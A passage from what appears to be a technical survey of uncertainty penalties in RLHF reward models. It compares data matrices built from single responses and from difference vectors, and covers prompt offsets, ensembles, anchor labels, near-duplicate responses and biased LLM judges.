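The learned policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times (C/κ)√(K/n), where n is the number of pairs, κ is the smallest slope of σ, and K is larger for richer classes of reward functions. For a linear head, a slightly modified C is at most the score of the difference between the target's and the reference's average embeddings, computed with the average of ddᵀ and no ridge term. This matches the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

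If the target is the reference itself, C is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, however poor the data. For a linear head, the proof starts with the reference's query vector, which is zero, so the reference's pessimistic value is also zero. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that policy's pessimistic value is at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true head, the policy's true lead over the reference is at least its pessimistic value, and therefore also at least zero.

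For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend a reference distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison. A better reference gives a higher floor. AdvPO would have the same floor if its region of plausible heads contained the true head, but a region built from M can exclude it.

Xiong and colleagues extend the result to the objective with a KL term. If the reference is the starting policy, its KL penalty is zero, so the learned policy's true reward must exceed the starting policy's by at least β times the KL divergence between them. This again depends on a valid confidence set. If the radius is tuned by experiment, this minimum improvement can be expected but needs to be tested.

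Coverage of individual steps is not enough for these guarantees. Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which the target policy takes each action at most C times as often as the data do at any single step, but produces some complete trajectories C^H times as often over H steps. With a ratio of 1.1 per step and 100 steps, the trajectory ratio is about 13,800. They prove that with step-by-step coverage alone, the worst-case loss does not shrink as the dataset grows, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a different algorithm from AdvPO, cites this result and also assumes coverage of complete trajectories. The fact that a new response uses words and phrases common in the preference data is therefore poor evidence that its reward is reliable. A linear head makes the requirement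 much weaker, because the data then need to cover directions of the embedding space rather than individual texts.

### Penalizing each response or the policy's average

Let q be a response's embedding minus its baseline, and let g be the average of q over the policy's responses. A per-response penalty subtracts b√(qᵀA⁻¹q) from each response's reward. A penalty on the average subtracts b√(gᵀA⁻¹g) once from the policy's value. Xiong and colleagues analyse both penalties with A = S, and AdvPO uses the penalty on the average with A = M.

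Subtracting a constant vector, as Xiong and colleagues do, works as well as subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt if the penalty applies to the average over prompts and the policy and the reference answer the same prompts. The prompt-dependent parts of the embeddings then cancel in the average. They don't cancel if the penalty applies to each response, so the constant vector works less well there.

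Xiong and colleagues see the main advantage of the per-response version in its simplicity, since a developer can give the penalized reward directly to PPO. The closed form that Zhang and colleagues derive for AdvPO makes the other version almost as easy. Because g·w is linear in w, the least favorable head lies on the boundary of the confidence region, and a Lagrange multiplier gives

w′ = ŵ − b A⁻¹g / √(gᵀA⁻¹g).

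The policy then trains on the ordinary reward w′·e(x,y), and the developer updates w′ as g changes. For example, suppose A is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, the fitted head is (1, 1), g = (1, 1) and b = 1. Then w′ is (0.98, 0.51), so the penalty roughly halves the weight of the poorly covered direction and barely changes the other.

The reference responses affect training only through g, because their average reward under a given w′ is the same for every policy. Zhang and colleagues justify the references differently, by showing that they add a term that draws the policy toward them and arguing that this helps if their average true reward is positive. However, the comparisons leave the reward's zero point arbitrary, so human choices don't depend on whether this average is positive. The argument from differences doesn't need this condition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AdvPO did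 better with references than without. It gained more on Reddit summaries than on assistant dialogues, which they link to the better quality of the summary references.

Zhang and colleagues call AdvPO less pessimistic because a penalty on the average reward never exceeds the average of the penalties on individual responses, and Xiong and colleagues make the same comparison for S. The smaller penalty is the right one for a policy's average reward, because an error in the head that overrates one response may underrate another. But the inequality assumes that both penalties use the same b, and developers can make either one milder by tuning b. After tuning, the two penalties still differ in how they treat rare responses.

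Suppose b = 1 and every response differs from the baseline by 1 along a well-covered direction, where A⁻¹ is 0.01. A fraction f of the responses also contains an untested feature of size 1, where A⁻¹ is 1. The learned reward adds 0.5 for this feature, although the feature has no real value. The per-response penalty is 1.005 for a response with the feature and 0.1 for one without it. The difference of 0.905 exceeds the 0.5 reward, so training removes the feature.

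Under w′, the extra penalty for the feature is f/√(0.01 + f²), where f is the fraction of responses that already contain it. The penalty is 0.10 if 1 percent of responses contain the feature and 0.71 if 10 percent do. It equals the bonus of 0.5 at about 5.8 percent, so, ignoring the KL term, the policy would learn to include the worthless feature in about one response in 17. This does little harm on average if the feature is a useless heading, but a developer should prefer the per-response penalty if the feature is dangerous medical advice.

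For the errors to cancel in the average, one linear head must also be right for every prompt. A policy that adds headings to half of its answers and removes them from the other half may have an average difference of zero in headings, but the errors don't cancel if people like headings in tutorials and dislike them in condolence letters.

Estimating g from a single batch adds further error to the penalty on the average. If the individual deviation score is 1 and the batch has 64 responses, as in AdvPO's experiments, sampling noise alone contributes about 0.125 to the score of the mean.

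### Within one prompt and across prompts

Prompt offsets cancel in group-mean advantages (the rewards of a prompt's responses minus their average), as they do in best-of-n sampling, and so does any amount that a penalty adds equally to all responses to one prompt. The shared part of an unsubtracted query does not cancel, because it is inside the square root, where it shrinks the difference between the penalties. In the example with scores of 10.005 and 10.045, the penalty contributes only ±0.02 to the two advantages, compared with ±0.32 when the shared part is removed.

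Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Xiong and colleagues include a per-response penalty P by adding P(chosen) − P(rejected) to the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, so here too only penalty differences between responses to the same prompt matter. If the chosen response has a penalty of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.3, the added 0.6 already accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the policy shifts less toward the uncertain chosen response.

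Averaging advantages over a batch of different prompts does not remove the offsets. In a standard policy gradient they add noise but no bias, because an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the expected gradient. Rescaling is less safe, because the scaling factor can depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. AdvPO keeps the size of its penalized rewards steady by multiplying them by a ratio of running mean rewards, and this ratio changes with the zero point because the mean of the original rewards does.

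Fixed thresholds fail outright. A rule that discards responses with a score above 1 would discard both responses in the example from Zhu and colleagues if the query has no baseline. Ranking prompts by unsubtracted scores would likewise send annotators the most unusual prompts, which may not be the ones where the better response is hardest to identify. A rule that has to work across prompts should use the cautious lead over a baseline response y₀ to the same prompt:

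r(x,y) − r(x,y₀) − γ√((e(x,y) − e(x,y₀))ᵀS⁻¹(e(x,y) − e(x,y₀))).

Offsets cancel in this expression. If the confidence set contains the true head and γ is at least its radius b, a response with a cautious lead above zero is better than the baseline y₀. In best-of-n sampling, a developer can include y₀ among the candidates and return it whenever no other candidate has a positive cautious lead.

### Published methods by matrix and query

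The table groups the methods by what goes into their data matrix and their query. LWUN-s is the per-response penalty that Zhang and colleagues compare with AdvPO. The distance penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* fits neither row, because its covariance matrix isn't computed from the preference pairs.

| Data matrix | Query: single response or plain average | Query: baseline subtracted |
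|---|---|---|
| M (single responses) | LWUN-s and AdvPO without references (Zhang and colleagues) | AdvPO with references (Zhang and colleagues) |
| S (differences) | Pessimistic maximum likelihood with v = 0 (Zhu and colleagues) | Pessimistic maximum likelihood with a nonzero v (Zhu and colleagues); both penalties and the search for new comparisons (Xiong and colleagues); the coverage coefficient for linear rewards (Zhan and colleagues); Saha's rule for choosing duels |

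## Dealing with the part of the embedding that belongs to the prompt

If the baseline answers the same prompt as the response, subtracting it removes everything in the embedding that depends on the prompt alone. To see what remains, split the embedding into three parts:

e(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y).

The prompt part a(x) is the same for every response to x. The response part b(y) records features that a text has under any prompt, such as its length. The interaction c(x,y) records whatever depends on the combination, such as whether the text answers the question. (The exact split depends on which prompts and responses we average over, but the argument below does not.) For two responses to one prompt,

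e(x,y₁) − e(x,y₂) = b(y₁) − b(y₂) + c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂).

The reward splits in the same way, and w·a(x) is a prompt offset.

### A new prompt with ordinary answers

Suppose the preference data contain 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, and each pair has one brief and one thorough answer. The embedding has one coordinate that is 1 for medical questions and 0 for everyday ones, and another that is +½ for brief answers and −½ for thorough ones. With a ridge term of 1, M has diagonal entries of 1 and 51, and S has diagonal entries of 1 and 101.

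Now a user asks a medical question. A brief answer and a thorough answer each have an M score of 1.002. Almost all of that score comes from the first coordinate, which no training prompt used. The difference between the two answers has an S score of only 0.0995.

S is right if people judge medical answers by the same standards as everyday ones. M's high score is then irrelevant, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two answers because it is the same for both.

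But people may want brief answers to everyday questions and thorough answers to medical ones. S can reflect this risk only through c(x,y). Suppose the embedding has a third coordinate, equal to the brevity coordinate on medical questions and to 0 elsewhere. The everyday pairs give no information about this coordinate, so the score for the difference between the two medical answers rises to 1.005. Without such a coordinate, the score stays at 0.0995, and a linear head must give brevity the same weight on both kinds of question. The head will then rank the wrong answer first with low uncertainty, and more everyday comparisons will lower the score further.

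One way to look for the interaction is to make the same edit to answers to many prompts, such as cutting each answer to a third of its length, and compare how the embedding changes. The contribution of b(y) should be about the same each time, so systematic differences between everyday and medical prompts come from c(x,y). If there are hardly any such differences, a low S score on medical prompts is weak evidence that the reward is correct for them. Some labels should then go to unusual prompts even if their S scores are low.

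In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of new prompts from that of new kinds of response. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models, using another reward model as the gold standard. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, a standard reward model's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.705 with the gold rankings. When four other models answered the new prompts, the correlation fell to 0.587. So unfamiliar responses caused errors beyond any caused by the new prompts, which fits S's emphasis on how responses differ. The experiment provides little evidence about changes in people's standards, because the new prompts came from the same dataset and a single gold model judged every answer.

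### How much of the variance lies between prompts

*Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selecting responses across prompts, measured how much of the variance in the models' scores lies between prompts. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of single responses, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six models and effectively zero (−0.01) for the human ratings. On the earlier HelpSteer dataset, it was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen released models and 0.26 for the human ratings. Much of the models' variation between prompts therefore does not appear in the human ratings.

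Some of this variation comes from the responses themselves. When *Poolwise* replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, substantial clustering by the original prompt remained because answers to the same question resemble each other. The average of b(y) therefore differs between prompts, and subtracting a same-prompt average removes that difference too.

The levels also carry some information. On HelpSteer, the models' mean scores for each prompt correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the mean human ratings. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Same-prompt comparisons can provide some of this information indirectly. If they determine the weight on accuracy, a linear head will give lower scores to a prompt whose answers are all inaccurate. Models that also trained on absolute ratings could have learned the levels directly.

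These shares describe rewards, which depend on the embedding only along w. By the earlier calculation for independent responses, a between-prompt share of ρ makes the S score about 1/√(1−ρ) times the M score after subtracting the overall mean. Shares of 0.34 and 0.64 therefore give ratios of about 1.2 and 1.7. The ratio may be larger in other directions, because reward training increases the spread between responses to the same prompt specifically along w.

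A developer can measure the other directions from the stored embeddings. For n pairs of independently drawn responses, Σ ddᵀ/(2n) estimates the covariance within prompts. Subtracting this estimate from the covariance of all 2n embeddings gives an estimate of the covariance between prompts.

### Offsets in an ensemble

An ensemble has the same problem even if nobody computes M or S. Its members may assign different offsets to a prompt, and the variance of a single reward counts this as disagreement. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and take averages over the members. Then

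Var(r₁ − r₂) = E[((r₁ − E[r₁]) − (r₂ − E[r₂]))²] = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2Cov(r₁, r₂).

An offset shifts r₁ and r₂ equally within each member, so it cancels on the left-hand side. The table shows five members' rewards on two prompts.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, response 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prompt A, response 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
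| Prompt A, difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B, response 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Prompt B, response 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Prompt B, difference | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

On prompt A the covariance is 8, so the variance of the difference is 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. On prompt B the covariance is −0.4, so the variance of the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6. All members agree on prompt A that response 1 is better by one point, while on prompt B two members disagree about which response is better. Yet the single-response variance is 20 times higher on prompt A than on prompt B.

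Offsets can also distort the choice between responses to the same prompt. Write a member's reward as C + s₁, where C is its offset. Then

Var(r₁) = Var(C) + Var(s₁) + 2Cov(C, s₁).

The first term is the same for both responses, so it cancels if the penalty subtracts the variance, but the last term may not. With five members, C and s₁ can easily have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. If Var(C) is 8 and Var(s₁) is 0.1, the last term is then about 0.9 or −0.9, nine times the size of the real disagreement.

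Eisenstein and colleagues point out that offsets also make the ensemble's median and minimum meaningless. On prompt A, the minimum always comes from member 1. If the offsets vary more between members than the rest of their scores do, taking the minimum ranks responses as the member with the lowest offset does. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the averaged offset adds the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt.

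### Penalizing the sum of rewards

To remove the ambiguity, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each pair:

η (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

where η is small and positive. (Their formula adds this term to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, where the sign should be negative.) If the rewards of a pair are 7 and 5, the penalty pulls them toward 1 and −1 without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. Reward models that trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need this correction.

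With a linear head, the penalty also affects features unrelated to harmless offsets. In the earlier formatting example, both responses in 50 of the 100 pairs use formatting, and quality cancels in the sum of their rewards. If the formatting weight is f, each of these pairs adds η(2f)² to the loss, so training pushes f toward zero. Members that started with formatting weights of 0.3 and −0.2 will eventually both have a weight of zero, although the labels give no evidence about the value of formatting. The ensemble's uncertainty about a change in formatting is then zero.

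For a pair with midpoint m, this penalty contributes 8ηmmᵀ to the curvature of the loss, and an evenly matched comparison contributes ¼ddᵀ. At η = 1/8, these add up to exactly half of the pair's contribution to M. Using M therefore in effect treats each pair as one comparison plus one observation, which nobody made, that the two rewards sum to zero, with an error of standard deviation 2.

A safer correction leaves training unchanged and subtracts each member's reward for the same baseline response before computing the variance. This removes the offsets but keeps the members' disagreement about formatting, which appears whenever a response is formatted differently from the baseline.

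The correction cannot reveal errors that all ensemble members share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with a dialogue assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the outputs were lists, both for the policy trained on the ensemble and for those trained on three of its members. In most of their tests, subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward was also little better than using the mean alone.

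Hong and colleagues use a similar penalty for a different purpose. They attribute overoptimization to a growing spread in the length of last-layer embeddings, and try to limit it with batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which adds the square of the average reward in a training batch to the loss. This constrains individual offsets only weakly, because offsets with opposite signs cancel. A batch with rewards of 6 and 4 for one prompt and −4 and −6 for another averages zero, so it gets no penalty, while the pairwise penalty would be 100η for each prompt.

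Their explanation of why the method works doesn't match this formula. They give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, which would shrink extreme rewards individually. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average squared reward. The gradient of the squared average is the same for every reward in the batch and proportional to that average. Anyone reproducing the method should check which penalty the released code computes.

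The penalty made reward models agree more closely with the gold model in all four tests with new prompts or responses. In reinforcement learning, the gold score kept rising with the regularized reward model but leveled off halfway through training with the standard one. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 percent, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. *BaseReward* (2025) tested the pairwise penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1 in a multimodal reward model, and leaves regularization out of its default training.

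### Comparing responses to different prompts

All these corrections set the offsets by convention. The offsets cancel in policy training, so a developer needs to learn their true values only when comparing rewards across prompts.

One source of information is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the theory doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. The difference vector then becomes

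d = a(x₁) − a(x₂) + b(y₁) − b(y₂) + c(x₁,y₁) − c(x₂,y₂),

so S gains coverage in the directions in which prompts vary. If every prompt had an unrelated offset, linking 33,000 prompts would take at least 32,999 such comparisons. A linear head can need far fewer, because it only has to learn weights for the directions in which a(x) varies. One constant shared by all prompts remains undetermined either way.

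For n comparisons between independently chosen prompts, the expected value of S is λI + 2n(W + B), where W and B are again the covariances within and between prompts. This equals the expected value of M, apart from the term for the overall mean. The single-response matrix is therefore approximately right for a dataset of random cross-prompt comparisons, but developers don't usually collect preferences this way.

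Sun and colleagues also argue that comparing responses to different prompts produces more accurate labels, because rewards differ more across prompts than within them. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the absolute difference in their rewards. If rewards within a prompt are Gaussian with a variance of 1, 67.5 percent of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' average rewards are also Gaussian with a variance of 1, 72.5 percent of cross-prompt labels are correct. They prove that cross-prompt labels are also more accurate under other symmetric, single-peaked reward distributions and any accuracy curve that rises with the gap at a decreasing rate.

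More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful for choosing the best answer to a prompt. Suppose responses A and B answer one prompt, C answers another and the offsets are unknown. Comparing A with C and B with C measures the gap between A and B only indirectly. If all three are evenly matched, the two labels together estimate this gap with twice the variance of one direct comparison, so each label is only a quarter as useful for choosing between A and B. Sharing one head across prompts can reduce this loss, and the benefit for a trained reward model has to be measured, as a later section discusses.

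The more basic objection is that people may not be able to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues assume that label accuracy depends only on the reward gap. Under that assumption, comparing a poem with advice on fixing a program is no harder than comparing two poems whose rewards differ by the same amount. Hong and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as a model for directly comparable items, with a separate model for each prompt and a shared network that combines them. Annotators without a common scale might guess, or choose the response to the more interesting prompt. If the true gap is 2 and half of the labels are guesses, the apparent win probability falls from 0.88 to 0.69, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.8. Choosing by prompt would be worse, because the head would learn annotators' preferences among topics as if they were judgments of answer quality.

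Sun and colleagues propose another reward model that treats every response separately. A classifier learns to predict whether the response won its comparison, and its raw output serves as the reward. The curvature of the classifier's loss is a weighted sum of eeᵀ, so M is the matching data matrix. But when each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, every prompt has as many winners as losers, whether its answers are excellent or terrible. The classifier can therefore become certain that formatted responses win half of their comparisons without learning whether people like formatting. If responses were compared across random prompts, the win rate would also reflect the prompt's level.

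### Anchoring the reward with labels for single responses

The other source of information is an absolute label, or anchor, for a single response, such as an annotator's judgment of whether an answer is good enough to send. If the probability of a yes is σ(w·e(x,y) − τ), where the threshold τ is the same for all prompts, the label constrains the whole reward, including the offset. It also adds eeᵀ to the data matrix, apart from the usual weight, as a click does in an ordinary logistic bandit. In the formatting example, ten anchors on formatted responses of balanced quality would raise the formatting entry in S from 1 to 11 and lower a unit query's score from 1.0 to 0.30. This assumes that the threshold is known and that annotators apply it consistently.

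Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two anchors per response to train a reward model that outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s. The model treats a response's value to annotators as Gaussian, and the probability that response 1 wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here s represents disagreement among people. Unlike a score based on M or S, it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

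Their first proposition is that comparisons alone cannot identify r and s. Adding a constant to every mean leaves every win probability unchanged, as does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can even differ from prompt to prompt.

The second proposition states that two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ are enough to identify both. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response's value exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

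s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of judgments place a response above the lower threshold and 50 percent above the upper one. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. The bound on the estimation error depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so a large number of comparisons cannot compensate for too few anchors.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the anchors from model scores rather than human ratings. They scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge, then set the thresholds at two quantiles of the scores. If the existing reward model learned only from same-prompt comparisons, its offsets are partly arbitrary and carry over through the anchors. A single score per response also doesn't show how much people disagree, so that information has to come from split votes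 in the comparisons.

With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4 percent for the Bradley-Terry model, 78.7 percent for the Gaussian model without anchors and 79.9 to 83.8 percent for the Gaussian model with anchors, depending on the source of the labels. The gains were less consistent on the PPE-P benchmark. After training on the MultiPref dataset, the anchored model with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 percent on PPE-P, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3 percent. On RewardBench, the anchored model outperformed nearly all the baselines with only half of the anchors.

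Anchors also improved best-of-n sampling and PPO training, as measured by a gold reward model on 500 prompts. Best-of-n selection worked better when it used a low quantile of the predicted reward, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of s. This result supports penalizing responses that people disagree about, which is different from penalizing responses that the data don't cover.

The anchored models had access to labels from strong outside models, so some of their advantage may come from the knowledge in those labels. None of these tests depends on the offsets, so none shows whether the anchors set them correctly. Checking this would require comparing each prompt's average reward with human ratings, as *Poolwise* does.

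## When difference vectors give the wrong answer

A low S score guarantees a small reward error only if the embeddings are fixed, the true reward is linear in them with weights of moderate size, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for the reward that the developer wants. If any of these conditions fails, the score can be low where the learned reward is badly wrong, and the single-response matrix M is usually no better at detecting the problem.

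### Responses that lie close together

A correct program may differ from a wrong one by a single character. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two functions that should return the largest prime factor of n. The correct one checks whether each divisor j is prime, while the wrong one checks whether n is prime and so returns 1 for every composite number. Reward models tend to give such pairs very similar embeddings.

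This similarity weakens training. The gradient for the head has length (1−p)‖d‖, where p is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. For the layers below, let J_c and J_r be the derivatives of the two embeddings with respect to those layers' parameters. If ‖J_c − J_r‖ ≤ L‖d‖ for some constant L, the length of the whole gradient is at most

(1 − p) · ‖d‖ · √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second is the distance between the embeddings.

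Xie and colleagues measured gradients because an upper bound doesn't show that gradients grow with distance. They sorted pairs into bins with nearly equal predicted reward gaps, and within each bin, gradients were larger for pairs whose responses were farther apart. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients. Safety pairs, which often contrast a refusal with an answer, had much larger distances.

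Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by m/‖d‖, where m is a running mean of the distances. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy relative to the standard loss, in percentage points.

| Base model and training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 |
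| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

With five random seeds and half as much data, the gain on reasoning was 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and the other categories changed by about half a point or less. The problem remains on the coding pairs of RM-Bench, where accuracy stayed at chance, about 50 percent.

Xie and colleagues did not test uncertainty scores, but the S score is proportional to the length of the query vector, so a short query scores low even along a poorly covered direction. Suppose a correct and a wrong program differ only along one direction, by 0.05. The true reward gap is 4, so annotators pick the correct program 98 percent of the time. With a ridge term of 1, 400 comparisons of such pairs raise the entry in S for that direction from 1 to 2, and the score for the difference is 0.035. A head trained on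 these labels with the matching weight penalty, ½‖w‖², predicts a gap of only about 0.4, or a 60 percent chance that the correct program wins. The error of 3.6 is about 100 times the score.

S is in units of reward, so it is natural to compare it with the predicted gap. If annotators had compared no such pairs, the head might predict a gap of 0.015 with a score of 0.05. The ratio of the two doesn't depend on the query's length, and here it correctly shows that the order of the programs is unknown. But S understates how large the gap could be. A gap of 4 over a distance of 0.05 requires a weight of 80, while a ridge term of 1 amounts to assuming that weights are around 1.

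The mistake matters most when the baseline is a third response far from both programs. The two programs' penalties are then almost the same, and the arbitrary gap of 0.015 decides which program wins. GRPO can make this worse because it commonly divides advantages by their standard deviation within the group, so even tiny gaps produce a full-strength training signal.

M can't separate the two programs either. By the triangle inequality, their M scores differ by at most the M score of their difference, which is at most √2 times the S score of that difference.

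Dividing each query by its length would reveal that the direction is poorly covered, but would also raise the scores of harmless paraphrases. Xie and colleagues point out that a short distance can mean a near-duplicate or a difference the model has failed to represent. To distinguish these cases, a developer can group pairs with verified answers by distance. If accuracy is near chance for the closest pairs, their low scores are misleading. Rewording provides another check. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if a rewording that preserves meaning reverses its preference. If a paraphrase moves the embedding farther than a bug does, neither the reward nor the score gives much information about the bug.

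NormBT also changes which matrix is appropriate, because it weights each pair's loss. If ω is a pair's weight, the uncertainty about the fitted head is approximately H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where H sums ωp(1−p)ddᵀ and G sums ω²p(1−p)ddᵀ. The plain S matches neither H nor G. With fixed embeddings and a correct Bradley-Terry model, the unweighted loss already makes the best use of a large dataset, so NormBT's gains probably come from faster learning within the single training epoch or from changes in the layers below the head.

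### Embeddings that change or leave something out

S treats the embeddings as given, but reward training changes them. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the average distance between chosen and rejected responses changed markedly during training, on both datasets and with every variant of the standard loss. When they removed the running mean from NormBT, so that the weights depended on the raw distances, average accuracy fell from 73.6 to 67.8 percent, below the 72.3 percent of the standard loss.

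*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a related pattern, but it studied a language model rather than a reward model. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. If reward training has a similar effect, the layer that supplies the vectors for S would be among those that change most.

Computing S from the finished reward model avoids mixing old and new embeddings, and the embeddings then stay fixed while the policy trains. But the labels affect the score twice, because they shape the embeddings and also count as evidence about the head. Suppose training stretches the differences between training responses by a factor of 3 along some direction, but stretches those between new responses by only 1.5. Then, without any new labels, the scores of the new differences fall by half, ignoring the ridge term.

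The problem is more serious when the embedding omits a distinction between responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each two-thirds of the time. Two features distinguish the responses, but an embedding that records only the first gives responses 1 and 3 the same vector. Any reward model that uses this embedding must predict a tie between them. Their difference vector is zero, so its S score is zero, and the two responses also have identical M scores.

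Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the win probabilities, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from information lost when the embedding merges different responses. The agreement cost is the remaining loss from having to fit the win probabilities with a single reward. In the example, the embedding loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses, and the agreement cost is zero. Adding the second feature removes the embedding loss, but the agreement cost rises to 0.057 because the best single reward for a symmetric cycle is still a three-way tie. The total excess loss is unchanged, even though the S scores for all three differences approach zero as comparisons accumulate.

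In their experiments on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, adding dimensions to the embedding reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. These experiments gave each group of merged responses its own reward and did not use fine-tuned reward models, so they illustrate the tradeoff but don't show where a 4,096-dimensional last layer falls on it.

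Training the layers below the head can add a missing distinction. Two texts with the same embedding can have different derivatives J_c and J_r, so a gradient step can move their embeddings apart. The bound by Xie and colleagues excludes this case by assumption. Dong and colleagues prove that training the embedding and the reward together need not reduce either part of the loss. But their result concerns repeated rounds in which the responses shift toward higher rewards, so it doesn't rule out improvement on a fixed dataset.

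The reward from an implicit reward model, such as the one DPO defines through token probabilities, depends on the specific tokens as well as the hidden vectors. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as a chosen one but uses different words.

Freezing the embedding keeps S consistent throughout training. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach for a function that adjusts rewards during policy training, and its bound on the effect of drift then becomes zero. But training can't add a distinction that the frozen embedding lacks. To look for missing distinctions, a developer can train a simple classifier on the last-layer vectors to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If it fails there but succeeds on an earlier layer,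 the later layers have discarded the distinction. Retraining the reward model with other seeds tests for the effects of drift. If the retrained models disagree about responses with low S scores, the uncertainty lies in the layers that S treats as fixed.

### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Because S ignores which response won, biased labels add as much coverage as accurate ones. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse labels from language models that stand in for human annotators. Let δ be the judge's probability of picking the first response minus the human probability, and let d be the first embedding minus the second. With unlimited judge labels, the error in the fitted head is

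ŵ − w* = H⁻¹ E[δd],

where H is the average of ddᵀ weighted by the slope of σ between the two heads. The error therefore depends on how the judge's mistakes align with the difference vectors, as well as on their size.

For example, suppose that people are indifferent between the responses in every pair, and that the responses differ by 1 in length. The correct weight on length is then zero, but if a judge picks the longer response 60 percent of the time, the head learns a weight of 0.41. After 10,000 comparisons, the S score for a unit difference in length is 0.01, about a fortieth of the error. After a million comparisons, the score is 0.001 and the error is still 0.41. A judge who picks the response shown first 60 percent of the time makes mistakes of the same size, but if the order is random, these mistakes are unrelated to length and the learned weight tends to zero.

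Collecting labels where the score is high can expose a judge's hidden bias. Suppose a judge favors longer answers to coding questions by 10 percentage points and shorter answers to other questions by the same amount. If there are equal numbers of coding and other questions, the mistakes cancel and the weight on length is zero. If the developer then selects pairs with high S scores and 80 percent of them are about coding, the longer answer wins 56 percent of the time and the weight becomes 0.24. Checking in advance that the judge's probabilities are calibrated doesn't prevent this, because the check applies only to the original mix of pairs.

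Du and colleagues' answer is to model the bias. They write the judge's log-odds as w·d + a·b, where the vector b describes features that may sway the judge and a contains unknown weights. The information about w that remains after estimating a is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

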